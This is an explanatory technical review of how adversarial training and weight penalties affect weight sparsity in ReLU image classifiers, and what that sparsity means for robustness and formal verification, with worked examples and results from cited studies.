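# Weight sparsity in adversarially trained neural networks: how regularisers produce it, and what it does to robustness and formal verification

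## What is trained, attacked and verified

A neural network that classifies images computes its answer from a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Weight sparsity is the share of those weights that are exactly zero. An attacker can easily make an ordinarily trained network misclassify an image by changing the pixels by amounts a person would not notice. Adversarial training sets the weights so that the network withstands these small, deliberately chosen changes. Formal verification attempts to prove, for a given input, that no such change makes the network's answer wrong. Adversarial training and verification both depend on the weights, and a network with many zero weights is simpler to reason about.

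### The network and the permitted changes

The networks in question are feed-forward classifiers built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. In the notation of Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, a network with input x computes

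z₀ = x

ẑᵢ = zᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ, for i = 1, …, k−1

zᵢ = max(ẑᵢ, 0), for i = 1, …, k−2

f(x) = ẑₖ₋₁

Here Wᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i and bᵢ is its bias vector. The pre-activations ẑᵢ are the inputs to the ReLUs, and the activations zᵢ are their outputs. The last layer has no ReLU. It outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. Convolutional layers, which are usually used for images, fit the same equations because each is equivalent to an ordinary layer with a particular pattern of weights.

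The attacker may apply any ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε, that is, any change that moves no coordinate of the input by more than ε. The set of permitted inputs around x is therefore a box:

Adv(x) = {x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every coordinate j}

With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, typical values of ε are 0.1 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the box around it has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and even those are too many to check one by one. The box is also a narrow model of an attacker, so a guarantee for it does not cover rotated or blurred images that fall outside it.

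### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss, a measure of error, small on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst permitted version of each image in place of the image itself. With θ for all the weights and biases, y for the correct label and L for the loss, the objective is

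min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is the training. Computing the inner maximum exactly is far too slow to do for every image at every step, so adversarial training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point in the box around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
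3. Move any pixel that has left the box back to the nearest edge. This is the projection.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps. For a stronger attack, start again from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε from x. After the attack, the optimiser updates the weights as usual, but on the perturbed images. The attack on the next batch uses the new weights.

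PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the box, because the loss has many separate peaks there. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that an isolated, much higher peak could still exist.

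### PGD accuracy, true accuracy and verified accuracy

The quantity of interest is true adversarial accuracy: the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. (Leaving the input alone counts as a perturbation, so an ordinary misclassification is a failure too.) PGD accuracy is the share still classified correctly after a PGD attack. Verified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves, within its time limit, that no permitted perturbation changes the correct answer. An input that withstands everything certainly withstands PGD, and an input with a valid proof certainly withstands everything. Hence

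verified accuracy ≤ true accuracy ≤ PGD accuracy.

The two ends can be very far apart. Xiao and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with PGD at ε = 0.1 and no sparsity penalty, then gave a verifier up to an hour for each of the first 100 test images. The results were as follows.

| Outcome for 100 test images | Images |
|---|---|
| Verifier proved the image robust | 19 |
| Verifier found a successful attack | 4 |
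| Verifier ran out of time | 77 |

Verified accuracy on these images is 19%, and true accuracy lies between 19% and 96%. PGD accuracy on a larger sample was 95.04%, which suggests that most of the 77 undecided images are robust, but an attack's failure to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists. Low verified accuracy can therefore mean that the network isn't robust or only that the verifier ran out of time.

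PGD accuracy can overstate a network's true accuracy under attack, and exact verification can measure by how much. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) determined, for several networks, whether each MNIST test image had an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation. For a small adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the two were close, with PGD accuracy at 90.97% and true accuracy at 90.26%. The gap grew with the size of the perturbation. At ε = 0.4, a network with certified training, which minimises provable bounds on the error instead of the error under attack, had a PGD accuracy of 60.78% and a true accuracy of 51.02%.

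### What a verifier has to solve

For an input x with correct label y, the verification question is a minimisation of the margin between the correct logit and each other logit:

m(x) = min over x′ in Adv(x) and labels j ≠ y of [ f(x′)ᵧ − f(x′)ⱼ ]

If m(x) is positive, the network is robust at x. If it is negative, the point x′ that attains it is a successful attack. PGD finds one x′, which gives only an upper bound on m(x). Proving robustness requires a lower bound above zero.

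A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is faster because it checks a larger, simpler set that contains every output the network can produce. If this larger set contains no wrong answer, robustness is proved. If it does contain one, the question stays open, because the network may never produce that answer. On the small MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues examined, the best incomplete method certified robustness to less than half of the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest real attack. A complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some inputs undecided, but it can resolve more of them if given more time.

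The exact problem is hard because each ReLU can be either on or off. For a given input, a ReLU that is on passes its value along, and one that is off outputs zero. If the state of every unit is fixed, the network becomes a linear function. The conditions for each unit to be on or off become linear inequalities, and finding the smallest margin becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But the right pattern of states is unknown beforehand, and n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns.

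Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, claimed that deciding whether some input in a given region leads to an output in a given region is NP-complete in general. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known algorithm avoids exponential time on the worst cases. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them. The first half, which shows that solutions are quick to check, requires a short certificate that such an input exists. Katz and colleagues had used the input itself, without showing that a real-valued input always has a short description. The repaired proof uses the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which one linear program can check.

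The second half translates logical formulas into networks, so that a bad input exists exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. The obstacle is that inputs are real numbers and truth values are not. Two ReLUs overcome it, because the expression

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one layer and a single output, so shallowness alone is no escape. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, treated classification robustness under ℓ∞ perturbations specifically and placed it in co-NP, the mirror class in which the answer "not robust" has the short certificate. For a network without ReLUs, where every unit is linear, the same question takes only polynomial time.

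### Stable and unstable ReLUs

The worst case is exponential in the number of units whose state is uncertain, which for a small box can be far below the total. Before searching, a verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each pre-activation over all permitted perturbations. A unit is stable if l ≥ 0, when it is always on and the verifier can treat it as linear, or if u ≤ 0, when it is always off and the verifier can replace it with zero. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and the verifier may have to consider both states. Whether a unit counts as stable depends on the bounds as well as the network, because loose bounds leave some units classed as unstable that never switch.

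Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of identical design, with 4,804 ReLUs each, at ε = 0.1. The network with certified training had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image, and the verifier needed 3.5 seconds. The adversarially trained network had 546, and the verifier needed 136 seconds. Unstable ReLUs probably don't explain the whole difference, because the bounds also ruled out twice as many wrong labels in advance for the first network. Still, the comparison shows that size alone does not determine verification time. The network for which 77 of 100 images were left undecided had the same design and about 1,518 unstable ReLUs per image.

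Current verifiers build on the same distinction. α,β-CROWN, which ranked first in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), computes fast linear bounds on a graphics processor. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each case again. The competition report also notes a limit on what counts as proof, because many verifiers reason about real numbers, whereas a computer rounds when it runs the network. Ladner and colleagues therefore checked every claimed counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment, and put those that met the output condition only to within 10⁻⁴ in a separate category. The verdict on an input with a margin that close to zero can depend on the software.

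### What counts as a zero

Weight sparsity is the fraction of weights that are exactly zero. A weight of 0.0004 barely affects the output, but it still adds a term to a sum that the verifier has to handle. Gradient steps rarely make a weight exactly zero, so studies often set weights below a threshold to zero. Xiao and colleagues trained with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, then zeroed every weight with magnitude below 10⁻³. Other methods, such as soft-thresholding, build the threshold into the update itself. A reported sparsity of 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the weights were set to zero.

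The arrangement of the zeros also matters. Removing a whole unit deletes a column from one weight matrix and a row from the next, which leaves a smaller network with dense matrices and one fewer ReLU. Scattered zeros don't change the size of any matrix, and they remove a ReLU only if they happen to cut off a unit entirely. The computer must also record the positions of the remaining weights, which takes extra space. In a worked example in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), no storage scheme saved any space below 10% sparsity.

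Convolutional layers complicate the count because they are sparse by design. In the MNIST network above, each unit of the first layer takes input from only a 4 × 4 patch of the 784 pixels. Written as an ordinary weight matrix, that layer is about 98% zeros before training starts. A sparsity figure is therefore meaningful only if it is calculated over the weights that training can change.

Activation sparsity and gradient sparsity are easy to mistake for weight sparsity. Activation sparsity means that most units output zero for most inputs, which ReLUs bring about on their own. The units that output zero change with the input, whereas a zero weight is zero for every input, and a network with no zero weights can still have sparse activations. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concerns activation sparsity, and its "gradient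 sparsity" refers to derivatives at the activations.

A sparse input gradient, unlike sparse weights, means that the loss responds to only a few pixels. In a linear classifier the two kinds of sparsity nearly coincide, because a pixel whose weights are all zero has no influence. With even one hidden layer, the weights can be sparse when the gradient is not. For example, if 90% of the weights between 784 pixels and 100 hidden units are zero, and the zeros are spread evenly, each pixel still feeds ten units and can change the output.

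### Why one might want both sparsity and robustness

The need for networks that are both compact and verifiably robust is clearest in small devices whose errors are dangerous. Katz and colleagues worked on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and turns sensor readings about a nearby aircraft into steering advice. The designers intended the networks to run on board, so they have to be compact, and someone has to be able to show that a slight error in a reading will not reverse the advice.

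Setting weights to zero could make a network both smaller and easier to verify. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that sparsification can shrink models by a factor of 10 to 100 without significant loss of accuracy, though this figure is for the field at large, not adversarially trained networks in particular. Tjeng and colleagues observed that sparser weights made their networks easier to verify. But Mądry and colleagues found that a network must be considerably larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify unperturbed images. If robustness depends on this extra capacity, deleting most of the weights may destroy the robustness that the verifier is supposed to prove.

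## How much sparsity adversarial training produces without a penalty

Adversarial training pushes weights to zero in a linear classifier, because the best defence against an ℓ∞ attack is to ignore weak features. One would expect the opposite if robustness depends on extra capacity. Xiao and colleagues argue from the linear case that adversarial training implicitly makes networks sparse. The argument is sound for linear classifiers, although the effect differs from that of an ordinary ℓ1 penalty. However, the argument does not extend to the weights of a deep network.

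### The linear case

Take a classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, that predicts the sign of w·x + b. Its margin on an example is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). The attacker can choose each coordinate of δ separately, so the worst choice moves every coordinate by the full ε in the harmful direction, δⱼ = −ε y sign(wⱼ). Coordinate j then lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|. Adding up the coordinates gives

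min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The reduction is the same for every example.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this calculation to explain why even linear classifiers are easy to attack. If n inputs have weights of average size m, the attack shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. Their logistic regression model, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s without an attack and 99% under attack at ε = 0.25.

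An attacker limited to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in a given norm can reduce the margin by at most ε‖w‖⁎, where the dual norm ‖w‖⁎ is the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, and the ℓ2 norm (ordinary Euclidean length) is its own dual. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this result for convex losses in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. Adversarial training of a linear model needs no PGD, because the formula gives the worst loss directly.

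### An example with three features

Suppose that three features have average values μ = (1.0, 0.3, 0.05) in one class and −μ in the other. The average margin of a classifier with weights w and no bias is w·μ. Under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1, the best classifier of unit length solves

maximise w·μ − ε‖w‖₁ subject to ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1

Raising the third weight from zero to a small value t adds 0.05t to the average margin, but the attack subtracts 0.1t, so the weight should stay at zero. The other two features have means above ε = 0.1. The attack reduces each of those means by 0.1, so the solution is proportional to (0.9, 0.2, 0).

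An ℓ2 attack subtracts ε‖w‖₂ instead. This is 0.1 for every weight vector of unit length, so the best direction is still that of μ.

| Attack in training | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.957 | 0.287 | 0.048 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.1 | 0.957 | 0.287 | 0.048 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.217 | 0 |

The difference comes from how the two norms behave near zero. The ℓ1 norm increases at the same rate whether a weight is tiny or large, so a feature gets zero weight if its benefit doesn't outweigh that increase. The ℓ2 norm barely increases when a weight grows but remains small compared with the others. At ε = 0.4, the ℓ∞ attack would eliminate the second feature as well.

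The exact zero helps only slightly here. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the average margin is 0.922 with the sparse weights and 0.916 with the dense weights. Gradient descent would also tend to keep the third weight moving around zero without settling there, because each step pushes it toward zero by a fixed amount and can overshoot.

### How this differs from an ℓ1 penalty

Xiao and colleagues call the linear case equivalent to ℓ1 regularisation, but the norm enters the two objectives in different places. Write mᵢ for the margin on example i and ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) for the logistic loss. The objectives are

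ℓ1 penalty: average of ζ(−mᵢ) + λ‖w‖₁

adversarial training: average of ζ(−mᵢ + ε‖w‖₁)

An ℓ1 penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with constant strength λ. In adversarial training, example i pulls with strength εsᵢ, where

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(mᵢ − ε‖w‖₁))

The pull is 0.5ε when the margin left after the attack is 0, about 0.12ε when it is 2, and below 0.01ε when it is 5. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the penalty can therefore start to disappear once the model makes confident predictions. They added that this is not guaranteed, because a model that can't fit the data keeps its low margins, and adversarial training then makes the underfitting worse.

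The factor sᵢ also multiplies the part of the gradient that fits example i, so fitting and shrinking both weaken as sᵢ falls. Suppose some w and b classify every training example correctly even under attack. Doubling both doubles the margins left after the attack and lowers the loss, so the ℓ1 norm can keep growing. Adversarial training still influences which weights are small relative to the others, but it doesn't limit their overall size as an ℓ1 penalty does.

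The two methods also behaved differently when Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, on MNIST. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 was too strong, and training error stayed above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but brought no regularisation benefit. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that an ℓ1 penalty overestimates the damage an attacker can do. With several classes, it treats each output as if the attacker could perturb it independently, when a single perturbation usually can't be the worst one for all of them.

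In a linear classifier, an ℓ1 penalty can provide some of the robustness that adversarial training aims for. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) returned to the problem of distinguishing 3s from 7s at ε = 0.25. With a coefficient of 3.25, the error under attack was 43% for an ℓ1 penalty, 64% for a penalty on squared weights and 99% for the baseline. Error on unperturbed images rose to about 4%.

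### Linear regression and the lasso

The closest match to an ℓ1 penalty is in linear regression, where statisticians call the penalised version the lasso. For squared error, Ribeiro and colleagues showed that the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε turns the loss on example i into

(|yᵢ − xᵢ·w| + ε‖w‖₁)² = (yᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + 2ε|yᵢ − xᵢ·w| ‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁²

The middle term is an ℓ1 penalty multiplied by the size of the prediction error, so it is strong on examples the model fits badly and zero on those it fits exactly. In the lasso, the coefficient of the ℓ1 penalty does not depend on the error.

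Adversarial training and the lasso coincide when the average absolute prediction error is constant. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that this happens if the outputs yᵢ are nonnegative, every input variable averages zero over the data, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Each absolute error is then the target minus the prediction, and because the predictions average zero, the average error equals the average of the yᵢ. Each adversarial solution in this range is also a lasso solution for some λ. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with 10 input variables, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable weights as ε and λ varied, including the exact zeros.

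Adversarial training and the lasso differ most when there are more weights than data points. When ε is below a certain threshold, adversarial training gives the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The lasso only approaches that solution as λ goes to zero. This fit needs no more nonzero weights than there are data points, so in one of Ribeiro and colleagues' synthetic problems, with 60 points and 200 features, at most 60 weights need to be nonzero. A large enough ε makes every weight zero.

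*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2024) studies whether adversarial training finds the correct zeros in linear and logistic regression as the number of examples n grows. When ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, ℓ∞ attacks give a positive probability that the weights of irrelevant features are exactly zero. Attacks bounded in an ℓp norm with p strictly between 1 and infinity, which include ℓ2 attacks, do not. But even with ℓ∞ attacks, the set of nonzero weights remains wrong with positive probability however much data there is.

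Xie and Huo conclude that no other rate of shrinkage produces zeros. This seems too strong, because when ε shrinks more slowly, their formula puts the irrelevant weights at exactly zero in the limit for linear regression with independent, normally distributed inputs. In any case, the theory assumes that the statistician adjusts ε to the sample size, whereas in adversarial training ε describes the attacker and doesn't shrink as more data arrive.

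Training twice can correct the wrong zeros. The first fit is ordinary, and the second allows larger perturbations on features whose weights came out near zero. In the limit, this recovers the correct set of nonzero weights. In a simulated regression with 1,000 examples and ten features, seven of them irrelevant, the two-step method had an error in the weights of 0.025, compared with 0.050 for plain adversarial training at the 1/√n rate.

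### Why the argument fails for deep networks

For a general model, adversarial training penalises the sensitivity of the loss to the input. Xie and Huo proved that, for a smooth loss and small ε,

average worst-case loss ≈ average loss + ε × average of ‖∇ₓL‖₁

Here ∇ₓL is the input gradient, the same one that PGD follows. ReLU networks have kinks and don't strictly meet the smoothness condition, but the approximation is still a good guide where no ReLU changes state. In a linear model the input gradient is just w multiplied by the slope of the loss, so penalising the gradient also penalises the weights. In a network with one hidden layer,

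f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ max(wᵢ·x + bᵢ, 0)

the gradient of f is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units that are on. Weights can cancel in this sum. Take two inputs and two hidden units with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and give both units an output weight of ½. When both are on, the gradient is (1, 0). The network ignores the second input completely, yet none of its weights is zero.

The size of the weights is just as loosely related to the gradient. Multiplying wᵢ and bᵢ by 100 and dividing aᵢ by 100 leaves the function, and therefore its vulnerability to attack, unchanged, but makes unit i's contribution to the ℓ1 norm of the first layer 100 times larger. Without a penalty, the adversarial training objective is the same for both versions.

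Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, went beyond the approximation for small ε and proved what a form of adversarial training converges to. Their subject is the saliency map, a picture of the input gradient that shows which pixels most affect a prediction. They considered two-class problems and ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained to minimise the sum of

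- the average loss on the unperturbed examples,
- the average distance that an attacker can move the network's output towards the wrong class, and
- λ times a penalty on the squared weights.

The theorem applies in the limit where the numbers of examples and hidden units go to infinity while ε and λ go to zero. The perturbation size ε must shrink slowly enough relative to the growth in examples and hidden units, and λ/ε must approach a positive constant α. For example, a network trained on n examples can have n hidden units, with ε = λ = n^(−1/3). The data must have a continuous density that is positive everywhere in the input region, and training must come very close to the true minimum. Some function that an infinitely wide network can represent with a finite sum of squared weights must also achieve the lowest possible expected loss.

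Under these assumptions, some subsequence of the trained networks converges to a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α × (the smallest squared-weight cost of representing f)

The ℓ1 norm applies only to the gradient, and the weights appear as squares. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect sparse gradients, though it doesn't prove that any gradient entry is zero. It doesn't suggest that adversarial training will set individual weights to zero. The theorem's objective matches ordinary adversarial training only for special losses, which exclude the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. Lunk and colleagues expect similar results for some deeper networks but have not proved them.

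They found the predicted pattern in standard networks. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at several values of ε with weight decay held fixed. As ε increased, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient fell and more of its entries lay below each of several small thresholds. A small ε had this effect while barely reducing accuracy on unperturbed images. Published ResNet50 models for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, showed the same trend.

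A gradient can have more entries below a threshold simply because all of them have shrunk. Lunk and colleagues therefore also used Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't change when every entry is multiplied by the same factor. For a vector v with d entries it is

(√d − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂) / (√d − 1)

The sparsity measure equals 0 when all entries have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is nonzero. The results below are for networks with one hidden layer trained to tell frogs from ships.

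| Training | Hoyer sparsity of the input gradient |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 0.12 |
| Ordinary with weight decay | about 0.12 |
| Adversarial (ℓ∞) | 0.20 |
| The objective in the theorem | 0.22 |

Further runs with ResNet18 supported the link between sparsity and ℓ∞ attacks. Weight decay alone had very little effect on Hoyer sparsity at any strength. Training against ℓ2 attacks did not increase Hoyer sparsity, and lowered it slightly at larger ε. The ℓ2 result agrees with the three-feature example, in which the ℓ2 attack left the direction of the weights unchanged.

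Even the sparser gradients are not strictly sparse. In the ImageNet models, most gradient entries were extremely close to zero, but very few were exactly zero.

### Direct measurements of the weights

Inspections of MNIST networks provide the best evidence that adversarial training can produce zero weights. Mądry and colleagues compared an ordinary network with two adversarially trained ones that differed from each other only in their random starting weights. In the first layer, both robust networks used only 3 of their 32 filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image, and each of the three had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter rescales the image, and with the bias and the ReLU it computes max(αx − β, 0) for each pixel x, which sets dark pixels to zero. When α is 1, a pixel darker than β − ε produces zero even if an attacker changes it by up to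 ε.

It is less clear how sparse the rest of the network is. Mądry and colleagues described the second layer as "relatively sparse" but with a much wider range of values than in the ordinary network. The output weights were similar in all three networks, and slightly more concentrated in the ordinary one. They did not report on the large fully connected layer before the output, which contains about 98% of the weights. The striking zeros are in the first layer, which has only 800 of the network's more than three million weights. The zeros were also not enough to make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

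Xiao and colleagues wrote that networks trained with Mądry and colleagues' method "often learn many weight-sparse layers" and that they saw similar trends in their own networks. They gave no counts, and with adversarial training alone, their verifier still could not reach a result on most images.

Two other studies of MNIST also suggest that adversarial training makes weights sparser. Goodfellow and colleagues, judging from pictures of the filters, found the weights of their maxout network "significantly more localized and interpretable" after adversarial training. *A Study on the Uncertainty of Convolutional Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compared the weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network, after ordinary and adversarial training. In the first layer, most weights were smaller after adversarial training, and a few were unchanged or larger. The second layer only sometimes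 showed the same pattern. This is weaker evidence of sparsity than Mądry and colleagues' single-weight filters, because the smaller weights are near zero at most.

The filters with one nonzero weight seem to be specific to training against ℓ∞ attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports many of them in a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, but not in networks trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks. A thresholded pixel has zero gradient, so it provides no information to attacks that follow gradients, and PGD accuracy may overstate the robustness of networks with these filters. The same study found that such networks were often more vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients, though the number of filters did not consistently predict how much more vulnerable they were.

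Outside MNIST, the evidence for sparser weights is much weaker. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) has pictures of gradients and filters for CIFAR-10 networks. The gradients were sparser in all the robust networks, including the adversarially trained one, but the paper attributes sparser filters only to certified training and to a regulariser that enlarges the regions where the network is linear.

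The largest comparison, *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), found the opposite of the MNIST results. It compared the 3 × 3 filters of 71 ℓ∞-robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with those of ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. It counted a filter as sparse if its largest weight was at most 1% of the largest weight in its layer. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the robust networks had fewer sparse filters at most depths. The exceptions were the first layers and, on CIFAR-10, the deepest ones. The ImageNet results were less conclusive because the ordinary networks also had few sparse filters and the sample was small.

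This count differs from weight sparsity because Gavrikov and Keuper call a filter sparse only if all its weights are near zero. A filter with one large weight and eight exact zeros doesn't qualify, so the count would miss the zeros that Mądry and colleagues found inside filters. The networks also differed in training data, since some of the robust ones had extra data that their ordinary counterparts did not. Still, adversarial training left fewer filters that were entirely near zero, which are the easiest weights to remove. That fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that robustness requires more capacity.

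MNIST is probably a special case. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a threshold between the two removes most of a small perturbation, and a filter needs only one weight to apply that threshold. In colour photographs, intermediate values carry much of the information, and a threshold would destroy that information. Gavrikov and Keuper found thresholding filters in the first layer of almost all the robust CIFAR networks too, but those filters combined the colour channels, and the networks' deeper layers had more varied filters than the deeper layers of ordinary networks.

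## Which penalties set weights to zero

Adversarial training alone has produced clear zeros only in the first layer of MNIST networks, so getting a sparse robust network usually means adding a penalty on the weights. How the penalty treats small weights determines whether they end at zero or only near it. Most of the experiments below used ordinary training without attacks, but the update rules still apply to adversarial training because an attack changes the gradient of the loss but not the gradient of the penalty.

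### Three update rules

Let w be a single weight, g the slope of the training loss with respect to w on the current batch of images, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. Weight decay comes from the penalty (λ/2)w², whose slope is λw. The ℓ1 penalty λ|w| has slope λ when w is positive and −λ when w is negative. One step of each rule is

weight decay: w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

ℓ1, gradient step: w ← w − ηg − ηλ sign(w)

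ℓ1, proximal step: u = w − ηg, then w ← sign(u) max(|u| − ηλ, 0)

The proximal step, or soft-thresholding, first takes a gradient step on the loss to get u, then moves u towards zero by ηλ, stopping if it reaches zero. The new weight w minimises ½(w − u)² + ηλ|w|, a compromise between staying close to u and having a small absolute value.

Suppose w starts at 0.025 and the loss has zero gradient with respect to w. Let ηλ = 0.01 for the ℓ1 penalty and ηλ = 0.5 for weight decay, to make the shrinkage visible.

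| Step | Weight decay | ℓ1, gradient step | ℓ1, proximal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.00625 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.00313 | −0.005 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.00156 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.00078 | −0.005 | 0 |

Weight decay shrinks a weight by a fixed fraction at each step, so the weight approaches zero but never reaches it. A gradient step on the ℓ1 penalty instead subtracts a fixed amount from the weight's magnitude, so a weight close to zero overshoots and then oscillates around zero. Of the three methods, only the proximal step for the ℓ1 penalty produces exact zeros, because it sets a weight to zero whenever the subtraction would carry it past zero.

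The gradient step has trouble at zero because |w| has no single slope there, and any value from −1 to 1 is valid. According to *Non-linear, Sparse Dimensionality Reduction via Path Lasso Penalized Autoencoders* (2021), the two methods differ because the proximal step uses this range of slopes and gradient descent can't. In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2022) tried gradient descent on lasso problems with a known exact solution, and it never reached a sparse solution, even with the best of four learning rates. *Stochastic Training of Neural Networks via Successive Convex Approximations* (2017) notes that such training needs a further thresholding step; Xiao and colleagues' cutoff at 10⁻³ is one example.

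The loss usually has a nonzero slope g, which opposes the penalty. Soft-thresholding keeps a weight at zero as long as |g| ≤ λ, whereas under weight decay any nonzero g moves it. For a loss of ½(w − c)², where c is the value the loss alone would choose, weight decay settles at c/(1 + λ) and the ℓ1 penalty at sign(c) max(|c| − λ, 0). With λ = 0.1 and c = 0.05, weight decay gives 0.045 and the ℓ1 penalty gives 0. With c = 1, they give 0.909 and 0.9, so the ℓ1 penalty also shrinks a weight that the network needs. *Flexible, Non-parametric Modeling Using Regularized Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as a drawback of the lasso, since an ideal penalty would strongly shrink only the unnecessary weights.

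In minibatch training, the gradient g changes from batch to batch, and a single batch with |g| > λ makes a zero weight nonzero. Soft-thresholding therefore produces exact zeros at every step, but which weights are zero can change. The algorithm in *Sparse Deep Learning Models with the ℓ1 Regularization* (2024) applies soft-thresholding to the weights after each batch, with a separate λ for each layer, and updates the biases by ordinary gradient descent.

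### Why the optimiser matters

How far a penalty can move a weight depends on the learning rate as well as on λ. Xiao and colleagues trained their MNIST networks with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, an ℓ1 coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 32 images, for 70 epochs, or passes through the 60,000 training images. The number of steps is

70 × 60,000 / 32 = 131,250

Under plain gradient descent, the penalty would move a weight by ηλ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per step, or at most 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ over the whole of training, so a weight of 0.05 would hardly change. The penalty would bring very few extra weights below the 10⁻³ cutoff, only those that would otherwise have ended between 0.001 and about 0.00126. Weight decay with a coefficient of 5 × 10⁻⁴ would shrink each weight by less than 1%.

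Xiao and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. With its common settings, and leaving out a correction for the first steps, the update is

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

s ← 0.999s + 0.001g²

w ← w − ηm / (√s + 10⁻⁸)

Here g is the gradient of the whole objective, penalty included. If the loss gradient is negligible and w is positive, g equals λ at every step. Then m and √s both approach λ, and the step is

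10⁻⁴ × (2 × 10⁻⁵) / (2 × 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 10⁻⁴

The coefficient λ cancels out. Adam moves the weight 50,000 times as far per step as plain gradient descent does, and brings a weight of 0.05 to zero in about 500 steps, roughly a quarter of an epoch.

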